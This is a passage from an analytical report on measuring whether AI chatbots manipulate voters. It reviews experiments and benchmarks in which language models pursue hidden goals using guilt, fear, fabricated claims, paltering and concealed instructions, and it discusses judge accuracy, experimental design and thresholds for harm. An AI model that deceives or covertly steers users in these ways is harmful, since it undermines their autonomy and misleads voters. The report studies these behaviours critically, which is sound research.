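| Tell people how the chatbot influenced them, then ask whether they stand by the change | Breakey's "sunlight test" | People who defend a bad decision out of pride |

### Counting cues

A manipulative cue is a feature of a message that researchers count as a sign of manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) counted cues and measured effects in the same conversations. They call the rate at which a model uses cues its *propensity* and its success in changing beliefs and behaviour its *efficacy*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements.

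Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- *Told to manipulate*: the model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
- *Given only the goal*: the same model had the hidden goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- *Flip cards*: participants read short one-sided arguments on cards, with no AI involved.

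Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented.

A second language model checked every chatbot reply in the policy experiments for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the model given only the goal.

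The chatbot with more than three times the rate of cues was not clearly more effective on public policy:

| Outcome in the policy experiments | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided or already on the chatbot's side, and moved at least halfway to full agreement | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Started on the other side and switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the chatbot's side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
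| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

None of the differences between the two chatbots is statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to show that the two were equally effective. For switching sides, the data are compatible with anything from a three-point disadvantage for the manipulative instructions to a ten-point advantage.

In the domains other than policy, the model told to manipulate sometimes did better than the model given only the goal. It got 55% of people to switch to the other health supplement, compared with 41% for the goal-only model and 46% for the flip cards. Among people who already leaned towards the investment it was promoting, it got 49% to commit much more heavily, compared with 42% for the goal-only model.

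We also can't attribute those differences to the cues. The goal-only model's instructions also told it not to deceive, so the two chatbots may have differed in honesty as well as in their use of guilt and fear. In the health experiments, participants rated the goal-only model as less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3), which might have made it less persuasive regardless of the cues it used. The judge did not score the health or investment conversations.

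#### Why the correlations can mislead

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position if their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if they contained attacks on an out-group or doubts about their surroundings. These are correlations, so they don't establish that guilt trips backfire.

However, the researchers randomised the chatbot's instructions and not the individual cues. A chatbot may resort to guilt when a user resists, and resistant users are less likely to change their minds anyway. Suppose a guilt trip raises everybody's chance of switching by five percentage points:

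| | Receptive users | Resistant users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt trip | 32 of 80 switch (40%) | 2 of 20 switch (10%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Guilt trip | 9 of 20 switch (45%) | 12 of 80 switch (15%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

The guilt trip makes both kinds of user more likely to switch, but people who received one switched 13 percentage points less often than people who didn't, because most of them were resistant to begin with.

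The subject of a conversation can also distort the correlations. One of the American policies discussed was ending federal funding for public broadcasters. Anyone arguing for that is likely to cast doubt on the news media, which counts as the cue of making people doubt their surroundings. If people were also easier to persuade on that policy, the cue would seem effective even if it did nothing. Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory and did not correct for having tested many of them, so some may be due to chance.

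#### Can a judge recognise a cue?

The cue counts depend on the judge's accuracy. It was right 94.8% of the time on easy, clear examples labelled by outside experts, but the researchers' figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the examples with no manipulative cues. A similar false alarm rate on real replies would account for about half of the goal-only model's 8.8%, but little of the gap between 8.8% and 30.3%.

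The researchers also tested the judge on replies that an earlier version had flagged, many of them borderline, and it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time. Errors in the human labels may explain this as much as errors by the judge. When experts reviewed a small sample, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and their agreement with the lay labellers was slightly below zero.

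Other researchers have had similar trouble. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two team members labelled manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a similar scale, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was at most 0.11. Such low agreement is to be expected if "manipulation" has many borderline cases. An assessor should therefore publish examples of what the judge counted as manipulative, and trust large differences between chatbots more than the rate for any one of them.

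#### What the list leaves out

Choosing cues also means taking a view of what manipulation is. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating or inventing a danger, so a truthful warning that B has promised to close the hospital should not count. Their definition of an appeal to guilt has no such condition, so it would cover both of Barnhill's stories about Janice, including the one where she has embezzled money and has good reason to feel guilty.

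None of the eight cues is simply a false statement. The labelled chatbot in case 2 could calmly misquote B's housing policy and score zero. So could the assistant in case 3, which argues for A without admitting that it was instructed to. This is a serious gap because of how language models persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that they mostly use logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people lean more on emotion, other people's experiences and social pressure. A list of emotional cues could therefore miss a chatbot that misleads people with bad evidence.

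### Checking the facts

Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy by having a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims that chatbots had made in their experiments on UK political issues. Its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

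| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on examples of persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Instructions to use facts and evidence, the most persuasive kind, also made claims less accurate. With them, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Those chatbots also made four times as many claims, so a typical conversation contained six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

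The chatbots in the election experiments of Lin and colleagues also relied on factual claims, some of which were inaccurate. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. An assessor therefore can't assume that both sides' chatbots are equally accurate, even if they use the same model.

#### Did the false claims do the persuading?

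A chatbot that makes more claims will probably make more false ones, but its persuasiveness might come entirely from the true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for this. They told one large model to use fabricated information, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it more persuasive. Across all their conditions, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The fabrication test is weak, though, because 2.5 points is a small increase.

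*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant had said they were unsure about. When the model was allowed to lie, 23% of its claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, and belief in them rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was instructed to argue accurately, 6% were clearly false and belief rose by 4.6 points. The accuracy instruction barely changed how well the model argued against conspiracy theories.

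Part of the reduction occurred because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to do so truthfully. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory instead. In the remaining conversations, the truthful version kept 64% of the effect, which suggests that roughly a third of the original effect depended on the model being free to lie. This estimate is rough because the researchers recruited the two groups for separate experiments and did not assign people at random between them.

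These results can be reconciled. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so a model restricted to the truth had few arguments for them. An ordinary policy question has true arguments on both sides, so a chatbot may lose less persuasiveness by giving up the false ones. An election probably falls in between, depending on the claim. There may be many true arguments for A's housing policy but none for the story that B plans to close the hospital.

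Costello and colleagues also show that fact-checking can't catch every way of misleading people. Even in the most accurate quarter of the truthful conversations, belief in the theories rose by about five points. The model could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, which philosophers and psychologists call *paltering*.

#### Is persuasion by partly false facts manipulation?

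A chatbot might make 22 claims in favour of A, seven of them false, to a voter who then switches to A. If the campaign knew about the falsehoods, this was deliberate manipulation under the working definition. More often, the campaign probably asked for a persuasive chatbot and never checked what it told people. That fits careless manipulation well, particularly now that published research has linked instructions to be persuasive with inaccuracy, but it is not deliberate manipulation.

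Whether anyone manipulated her *vote* depends on what she would have done after hearing only the 15 true claims. If she would still have switched, the false claims misinformed her but didn't change her vote. An accuracy score can't show what she would have done. It also gives every error the same weight, though inventing a hospital closure matters much more than getting the year of a speech wrong.

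Users also can't check 22 claims during a conversation. Costello and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot promoting conspiracy theories as more informative than the one debunking them, and its arguments as stronger. Users' impressions are therefore a poor substitute for fact-checking. But a long answer isn't manipulative just because it is hard to check, since the same is true of an encyclopedia. The case for manipulation is stronger if a campaign lengthened the replies because it had found that users stopped asking questions when replies got longer.

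### Asking the people who were influenced

If manipulation is hidden influence, researchers need to know whether people noticed the influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems to discuss with a chatbot. One version was designed to help, and two were designed to covertly steer people towards a harmful option. One of those two also had a list of psychological tactics.

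Afterwards, participants commented on the chatbot without being asked about its motives. In the financial problems, 13% of those who used the version with only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% for the version that also used tactics and none for the helpful version. In the emotional problems, the figures were 8%, 10% and 2.5%, respectively. At least three-quarters of each group called the chatbot helpful.

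These figures probably understate how many people noticed, since some will have been suspicious without saying so. Asking people directly can overstate the number, because the question itself can make them suspicious. Researchers can account for this by asking a control group the same question, as the stealth experiment on basic income did. But noticing does not protect people from open pressure, such as a guilt trip.

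A more demanding test is whether the influence persists when people learn about it. In the DISARM study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the interface flagged manipulative tactics and hidden incentives after the third reply and explained how they worked. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the flags and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

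So most of this influence depended on people not recognising it, or at least not having it pointed out. But the interface also told people that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a warning like that might reduce an honest adviser's influence too. To separate the effect of the warning from the effect of exposing manipulation, researchers would need to put similar flags on a chatbot with no hidden aim and see how much of that chatbot's influence disappeared.

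Researchers can also disclose the method afterwards and ask people whether they still endorse the change. This comes close to Bengio and colleagues' idea that rational persuasion leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. At the end of the DISARM experiment, participants learned the chatbot's hidden aim and rated its advice again, and both groups rated it lower than before. But they did not rate their beliefs again, so we can't tell how many would have taken back the change.

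After an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, Costello and colleagues told them that it had misled them, used a second AI conversation to correct its false claims, and asked about their beliefs again. Belief in the theory fell to between three and six points below where it had started. It seems that few people stood by the change. But the correction also gave them new evidence, so some of the fall may be due to that evidence rather than to learning that they had been deceived.

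For a campaign chatbot, a cleaner version would describe the method neutrally, for example "the chatbot chose arguments that had worked on people with your concerns", without correcting any facts. Half the participants would hear this description before giving their final view and half would not. The difference between the two groups' final views would show how much of the change depended on not knowing the method, though some people might reject a sound conclusion out of annoyance.

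### Benchmarks without people

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers test how models behave in standard scenarios. For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 scenarios on subjects such as shopping, life planning and civic participation. In each one, the model under test talks for four turns with GPT-4o, which plays a user with a set personality and vulnerabilities. Another copy of GPT-4o then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency, emotional blackmail and fostering dependency.

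This list is broader than Google DeepMind's and includes several kinds of deception. The judge also reads reasoning that the simulated user can't see, which may reveal an aim that the replies conceal. Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, with average totals above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, which suggests that developers can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

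Yue and colleagues also report that the simulated user's resistance fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This is not evidence about voters, because the simulated user was GPT-4o playing a person with scripted vulnerabilities. The model may give in because that is how such characters behave in stories.

Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of replies containing a cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the model given only the goal. They think this is probably because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. We therefore can't infer from a benchmark score how often real users will meet manipulation, let alone how often it will work.

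Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench as a single-turn benchmark for manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and tactics to keep people using a product. These patterns matter for consumer protection, but a chatbot could avoid all of them and still lie about a candidate.

Benchmarks are most useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, under identical conditions before release. They are therefore good evidence about whether a developer took care and some evidence about what a model attempts, but they are not evidence that the model changed anyone's vote.

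### Isolating the manipulative share

To find out how many votes a suspect method won, researchers need to compare two chatbots that differ only in whether they use it. Both should use the same model, pursue the same goal and write at the same length. Some existing work nearly meets this standard.

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, showed 120 people neutral replies and replies with similar content plus an appeal to authority, urgency, popularity or altruism. Their index of "behavioral vulnerability" averaged 0.22 for the neutral replies and between 0.46 and 0.58 for the others. But the sample is small, and the index combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, so a message that upset people without changing any decision would still raise it.

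Sabour and colleagues tested two manipulative chatbots that had the same hidden aim, but only one had a list of tactics. In the emotional problems, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases without the tactics and 41.5% with them. In the financial problems, the figure was about 60% for both. The tactics seem to have added little to the effect of the hidden aim, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

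A better experiment for the guilt trip in case 4 might work like this:

1. A model writes a factual reply for A at each turn, and fact-checkers or a second model remove any false claims.
2. For half the users, chosen at random, the system adds two sentences of guilt. For the others it adds two neutral sentences of the same length.
3. Scorers who don't know which version they are reading confirm that the two sets of conversations differ in guilt but not in length or in the number and accuracy of claims.
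4. Everyone says how they intend to vote, and the researchers compare the groups.

Replacing the guilt with more arguments instead of neutral sentences would test whether guilt works better than arguments, and a result of zero could mean that both work well. The same design can test other methods. To test false claims, researchers would give one group the chatbot's original claims and the other group corrected versions. To test the secrecy in case 3, they would give both groups the same arguments from the assistant but tell only one group that the assistant had instructions to favour A.

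Adding two more groups, one with guilt but no facts and one with neither, would show whether the methods overlap. Suppose that guilt without facts wins six votes in the earlier example, with 1,000 people in each group:

| | No guilt trip | Guilt trip |
|---|---|---|
| No facts about A | 500 | 506 |
| Facts about A | 508 | 510 |

The full chatbot won ten votes. Taking away the guilt trip would lose two of them, and taking away the facts would lose four. If neither method drives anyone away, either one alone would have won the remaining four. The guilt trip therefore adds two votes if the chatbot also presents the facts, and six if it doesn't. For a claim that manipulation changed the result, the right number is two, because the other eight people would have voted for A without the guilt trip.

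A difference of two votes in 1,000 is very hard to detect. By the earlier formula, the experiment would need 980,000 people in each group, or about 186,000 with a good measure of how people intended to vote beforehand. With 7,450 in each group and that measure, a result of exactly zero would still be compatible with the guilt trip adding or subtracting up to seven votes in every 1,000.

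## Deciding how much influence is enough

Suppose an enormous experiment did establish that a guilt trip won two extra votes in every 1,000. Some people would say that two votes are too few to call this manipulation. Their argument for a minimum size might go like this:

1. Almost every political message changes somebody's chance of voting a certain way.
2. If any such change counts as manipulation, almost all political speech is manipulation.
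3. A word that covers almost everything can't pick out what is objectionable.
4. A claim of manipulation therefore needs a minimum size of effect.

Almost every message probably changes somebody's chance of voting a certain way, though nobody could verify this. Kalla told Campaigns & Elections (*Do Campaigns Still Have the Power of Persuasion?*) that campaigns' efforts to persuade are mostly "not very effective", and his review with Broockman found an average effect of zero on vote choice in general elections. But an average of zero can include small gains and losses that cancel out, and no experiment could distinguish a change of one in a million from no change.

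The second premise is also true, but hardly anyone thinks every change counts as manipulation. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) rejects definitions that include reasoned persuasion because they don't fit how people use the word. The third premise holds only for the disapproving sense of "manipulation". The word "influence", for example, covers nearly everything and is still useful.

So the premises are acceptable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They establish that manipulation must be narrower than influence, and a minimum size is only one way to narrow it. It is also a bad way, because it sorts cases by the wrong feature:

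| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Honest arguments | A leaflet that few people read | A debate that changes many people's minds |
| Lies | A false rumour that almost nobody believes | A false rumour that decides the election |

Requiring a minimum amount of influence selects the cases in the right-hand column, but people who complain about manipulation usually object to those in the bottom row. A campaign that invents a story about B and convinces nobody has still tried to manipulate voters, so it counts as manipulation if the working definition covers attempts.

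### Means, effect and action

People who want a minimum level of influence seem right that the size of the effect must matter for something, even if it doesn't determine what counts as manipulation. An assessment may need separate thresholds for the means, the effect and taking action.

The threshold for means is how much deception or pressure makes an influence manipulative. Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, thinks that a manipulative statement fails to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to think a choice through. The word "sufficiently" implies a threshold but does not specify it. One ominous chord in an advertisement probably leaves viewers able to reflect, but ten minutes of terrifying music might not. An assessor could count a single deliberate lie about something important to voters as manipulation, but count an appeal to guilt only if the chatbot repeats it after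 the user has objected.

The threshold for effect is the number of votes a chatbot must change before it is worth saying that the chatbot influenced the election. It applies to both honest and dishonest chatbots.

The threshold for action depends on both, and on how much harm the action would do. The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* reproduces part of Sunstein's abstract, including his view that the case for a legal response grows stronger as attempts to bypass deliberation become more successful. A newspaper can correct a false claim that has misled only a few people, because a correction does little harm. Banning a chatbot also stops its honest arguments, so a ban needs a stronger justification.

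People sometimes have reason to act before there is any harmful effect to measure. In 2012, Facebook's researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this would change the emotions they expressed. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts. Sunstein says the experiment caused widespread alarm because people realised that a platform could use the same method to manipulate feelings.

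#### Rational persuasion can also be dangerous

Influence can be dangerous without being manipulative. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests and show them the evidence. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange deals among them and gain influence from each deal. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate persuaded senators to trade committee seats. The senators got committees they preferred, and Johnson became powerful even though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

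Binder thinks an AI system could do this on a much larger scale. Each person might benefit from a deal while wishing the AI had less power overall. Anyone who refused the deal would lose the whole benefit and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting. He concludes that persuasion can be "both rational and dangerous", but adds that competition between AI systems might limit how much power any one of them gained.

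Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, fears more broadly that very persuasive AI could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection. He uses "persuasion" for lies and emotional pressure as well as for true but selective facts. Much of what he describes would count as manipulation under the tests in this report's earlier sections, so Binder's argument is the better evidence that honest influence can be a problem.

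Suppose an assistant helps hundreds of local groups get what they want, and they support candidate A in return. Nobody has lied to them or pressured them, and political coalitions often form this way. The concern is that one company might control too many votes. Calling this manipulation would lead people to examine the conversations, which contain no lies or pressure. A threshold for action could instead specify how much of the electorate one company may influence, even by honest methods.

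### Why one point and not 0.99?

Suppose an assessor decides that an effect of one percentage point is large enough to matter. The campaign's lawyer asks about 0.99 points. A hundredth of a point seems too small to make the difference, so 0.99 must matter too. By the same reasoning, so must 0.98, and after 100 steps the assessor has to say that an effect of zero matters. The argument also works in reverse. If zero is too small to matter, and adding a hundredth of a point never changes that, then even an effect of 100 points is too small.

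Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version asks when grains of wheat become a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument is usually attributed to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. Most philosophers agree that the reasoning contains a mistake but disagree about where it is.

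**An unknown sharp boundary.** On the epistemic view, there is an exact smallest effect that matters, perhaps 0.62 points, but we can't find out what it is. One step in the lawyer's argument is therefore false. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, thinks that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that we can never know all the facts about its use. The view has the advantage of leaving ordinary logic intact, but even its supporters admit that it is intuitively implausible. It is hard to see how people's loose talk about "slight" effects could fix a boundary to the nearest hundredth of a point. The view also doesn't help the assessor, who can't apply a boundary that nobody can know.

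**Several admissible boundaries.** Supervaluationists think ordinary usage allows us to draw the boundary in many places, and that a statement is true if it is true wherever we draw it. Suppose the smallest effect that matters could reasonably be set anywhere from 0.5 to 2 points. Then an effect of three points matters and an effect of 0.2 points does not, while "an effect of one point matters" is neither true nor false. On this view, it is true that some exact figure is the smallest that matters, because this holds wherever we draw the boundary. Critics find this hard to accept, because it is not true of any particular figure.

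Supervaluationism suggests a useful procedure, whatever its merits as a theory of language. The assessor can check whether the verdict stays the same at every reasonable threshold and report the result. If it does, the lawyer's question makes no difference to the case.

**Degrees of truth.** Others think that "this effect matters" can be more or less true. On this view, it is very slightly less true of a 0.99-point effect than of a one-point effect, and enough slight losses add up to falsehood. This explains well why each step in the argument seems harmless. But it is unclear what it means for a sentence to be 0.7 true, or why 0.7 would be the right number instead of 0.6. Some cases also cannot be ranked. In the encyclopedia's example, two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, and there may be no answer to which is redder. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether a chatbot that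 lies a little is more manipulative than one that applies a lot of pressure.

Some of these solutions have the same problem at the next level. If the reasonable range for the minimum begins at 0.5 points, the lawyer can ask why it doesn't begin at 0.49. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

#### Drawing a line anyway

An assessor can set a useful threshold without solving the paradox. The exact number will be arbitrary, since there may be no reason to prefer 1 to 0.99, but there are good reasons to prefer 1 to 0.000001 or 50. Announcing the threshold in advance also holds both campaigns to the same rule.

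Measuring a chatbot's effect is a bigger problem than choosing between a threshold of 1 percentage point and one of 0.99. By the formula for sample sizes, an experiment would need about 392 million people in each group, more than the population of the United States, to reliably distinguish two chatbots whose effects differed by 0.01 percentage points.

A campaign can aim to stay just below a fixed threshold. Where the response can vary in strength, the assessor can avoid this problem by not setting one. For example, a fine could rise with the number of votes affected, and a newspaper can print the estimate and its range without calling the effect large or small. Only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to withdraw a chatbot before polling day, requires a threshold.

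### Small effects on many people

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington points out that dieters can use sorites reasoning on themselves. A dieter may not care about the difference that any one chocolate in the box will make. A company could reason the same way about conversations. Suppose its chatbot raises each user's chance of voting for A from 50% to 50.1%. No user would notice the change, and nobody could show that it altered any particular vote. But with a million users, it would win A about 1,000 extra votes.

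Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers is the best-known discussion of this problem. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes a version in which a victim is attached to an electric shock machine with a thousand settings. A thousand torturers each turn the dial up by one. The victim can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings but is in agony at the last. Each torturer can say that without his turn of the dial, the victim would have been in just as much pain.

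Parfit thought the torturers act wrongly and considered two explanations. One is that a person's pain can get worse without their noticing, so each torturer harms the victim slightly. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

The company with a million users made one decision, to give its chatbot certain instructions, and that decision won 1,000 votes. The company can't use the torturers' excuse, because it is like a single torturer who turns the dial through all the settings. Assessors should therefore add up its effect across all its users before comparing it with a threshold.

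The excuse is more tempting when many groups are involved. Suppose fifty groups run separate chatbots, and each uses a false story about B to get 20 people to vote for A instead of staying at home. A wins by 600 votes. Together the groups supplied 1,000 votes, so without them A would have lost by 400. But if just one group had done nothing, A would still have won by 580, so each group can truthfully say that it did not change the result.

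Parfit's second explanation implies that each group acted wrongly as part of the set. Nefsky objects that a group whose chatbot made no difference could ask why it belongs to the set that changed the result. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she argues that appeals to participation are not enough by themselves. We also need to explain how an act can help bring about a result without making the difference on its own.

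#### Does one of the small acts make a difference?

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) defends a simpler answer for many such cases, which is to judge an act by its expected effect. He imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases don't affect how many chickens suffer on a farm. But a customer who doesn't know how many the shop will sell that day has a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more chicken suffers.

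Kagan's reasoning applies to the fifty groups before the election, when none of them knows how close it will be. Suppose A's lead without their chatbots is equally likely to be anything from minus 10,000 to plus 10,000 votes. Each group's 20 votes then have about a one-in-1,000 chance of changing the winner. That chance is small, but the winner matters to millions of people. All fifty groups together have about a 5% chance of changing the winner.

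This calculation assumes that the groups know nothing more about the race. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues that the chance of making a difference is often too small for such calculations to give plausible verdicts. In a state where everyone expects A to win by 30 points, fifty dishonest chatbots have almost no chance of changing the result. Kagan accepts that an act has no bad expected results if we know it will change nothing. Anyone who still objects to the chatbots in that state must object to something other than their effect on the result, such as the lies.

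The torture machine is harder for Kagan, because no turn of the dial seems to have even a small chance of making a noticeable difference. He argues that such cases are impossible. If we ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he will say no at the first setting and yes at the last. His answer must change somewhere, even if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, and at that setting he feels something different.

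Nefsky replies that the boundary between one level of pain and the next may be vague, so no single turn triggers the change. Vance (2025), who quotes her account of these cases, agrees that there is no fact of the matter about when the victim's pain increases. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues instead that only our descriptions are vague. When people overfish a lake, there may be no exact point at which we should stop calling the fish population "healthy", but removing each fish, or every few, can still make the population a little less able to recover.

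Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly agrees with both sides. He argues that the leading theories of vagueness imply that there is a threshold in every case of this kind, as Kagan says, but that it may be one nobody can perceive. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing such a threshold may do no harm that matters.

Most of this dispute does not affect who wins an election, because the winner depends on an exact count. Counting errors complicate this slightly. Nefsky describes a machine that registers only whole kilovolts, with a margin of error. As someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, the temperature or the mechanism, rather than the last step, may determine when the display changes. A misread ballot could likewise change the result of a very close election. The reply in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* seems correct here. For any given set of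 errors, there is still some number of votes at which the official result changes.

The dispute matters more for outcomes that nobody counts, such as trust in elections. If trust declines gradually, each deceptive chatbot may do a little damage, and no group can excuse itself by saying that trust would have been low anyway.

#### Concentrated and scattered effects

The total number of votes isn't all that matters either. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, compares two groups of a thousand people, in which each person gives a barely perceptible shock to each of a thousand victims. In one group everybody shocks the same thousand victims, who suffer agony. In the other everybody has different victims, so a million people each feel one negligible pain. Both groups give the same number of shocks, but McMahan thinks the people who contribute to agony act much more wrongly.

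Votes can be similarly concentrated or scattered. A thousand votes may change who governs if they are all in one close race, but will probably change nothing if they are spread across a thousand races. The comparison is loose, since winning votes is not in itself a harm. Still, an assessor should probably report the votes for each contest as well as the national total.

### Four possible thresholds for effect

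Suppose two million people vote in a contest between A and B, 100,000 of them use A's chatbot, and 1,000 of those users switch from B to A because of it. Those 1,000 people are 1% of the chatbot's users and 0.05% of all voters. Whether that is enough influence depends on which of four standards the assessor uses.

#### Detectable in a study

Whether researchers can detect an effect is a poor test of whether it is large enough to count, because detection depends on the study as much as on the chatbot. A study with 1,000 people in each group would probably miss a one-point effect that a much larger study would detect. A company that wanted its chatbot's effect to go undetected could pay for a small study.

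Detectability still matters for deciding what anyone can claim to know. But an effect too small to detect can change the result of a close election, and a large enough study can detect an effect too small to matter.

#### Larger than ordinary campaigning

Comparing the chatbot with leaflets, phone calls and canvassing shows whether it gives a campaign a new kind of power. Those methods have an average effect of about zero on vote choice in general elections, so a shift of one percentage point among the chatbot's users would be unusually large.

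This standard varies with the contest. In a brief for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman suggest that advocacy groups may get more for their money in primaries and ballot measures, so a chatbot there would need a larger effect to seem excessive. The standard also changes over time. Once most campaigns use chatbots, chatbots will be part of ordinary campaigning, and their effect will no longer seem excessive. And since ordinary campaigns sometimes lie, a chatbot with no more influence than they have may still be manipulative.

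#### Large enough to change the result

To find out whether the chatbot changed the winner, the assessor compares its effect with A's lead. If A has *a* votes and B has *b*, the lead is *a* − *b*. When one voter switches from B to A, A has *a* + 1 votes and B has *b* − 1, so the new lead is:

(*a* + 1) − (*b* − 1) = *a* − *b* + 2

A voter who switches from B to A changes A's lead over B by two votes, while someone who votes for A instead of staying at home or voting for a third candidate changes it by only one. Kalla and Broockman note that persuading an opponent is therefore worth up to twice as much as mobilising a supporter, if the effect lasts until Election Day.

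Let *s* be the number of people who switched from B to A, minus any who switched the other way. Let *t* be the lead that A gained from changes in turnout. The chatbot changed the winner if A's actual lead was smaller than 2*s* + *t*. In the example, 1,000 people switched, so A's lead grew by 2,000. If A won by 1,500 votes, B would have won by 500 without the chatbot. If the chatbot had instead brought out 1,000 extra supporters of A, A would still have won by 500 without it.

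The same rule shows how persuasive a chatbot must be. If all its influence comes from switching, the share of users who must switch to account for A's whole lead is the lead divided by twice the share of voters who use the chatbot:

| A's lead, in percentage points | 1% of voters use the chatbot | 10% use it | 50% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% must switch | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
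| 2 | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | Impossible | 50% | 10% |

A campaign chatbot that reaches one voter in a hundred can decide only a very close race, unless it is extraordinarily persuasive. An assistant that half the electorate uses could reverse a two-point result by changing the votes of just over one user in fifty.

This is the right standard for the claim that a chatbot decided an election, but a poor one for judging the chatbot itself, because the closeness of the race has nothing to do with how the chatbot behaved. The same 1,000 votes would change the result in one state but not in another. Nobody knows the lead before the election, so a regulator would have to work with the probability of changing the result, as in the example of the fifty groups.

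#### Harmful to the individual

One deceived voter may have a complaint even if candidate A wins by a million votes. But a threshold based on harm to her interests would exclude most election manipulation, because a single vote almost never decides an election. She will usually have the same government whichever way she votes, so tricking her into voting for a candidate who would raise her taxes will rarely affect what she pays.

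The threshold works better if it includes other harms. A voter who spends weeks worrying about a hospital closure that the chatbot invented is worse off even if her vote stays the same. Manipulation can also wrong people without harming them. Sunstein's main objections include that it fails to respect people's autonomy and is an affront to their dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

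If each manipulated voter has grounds for complaint, the assessor needs to count everyone the chatbot moved with lies, in either direction, and not just the net change in votes.

#### Choosing between them

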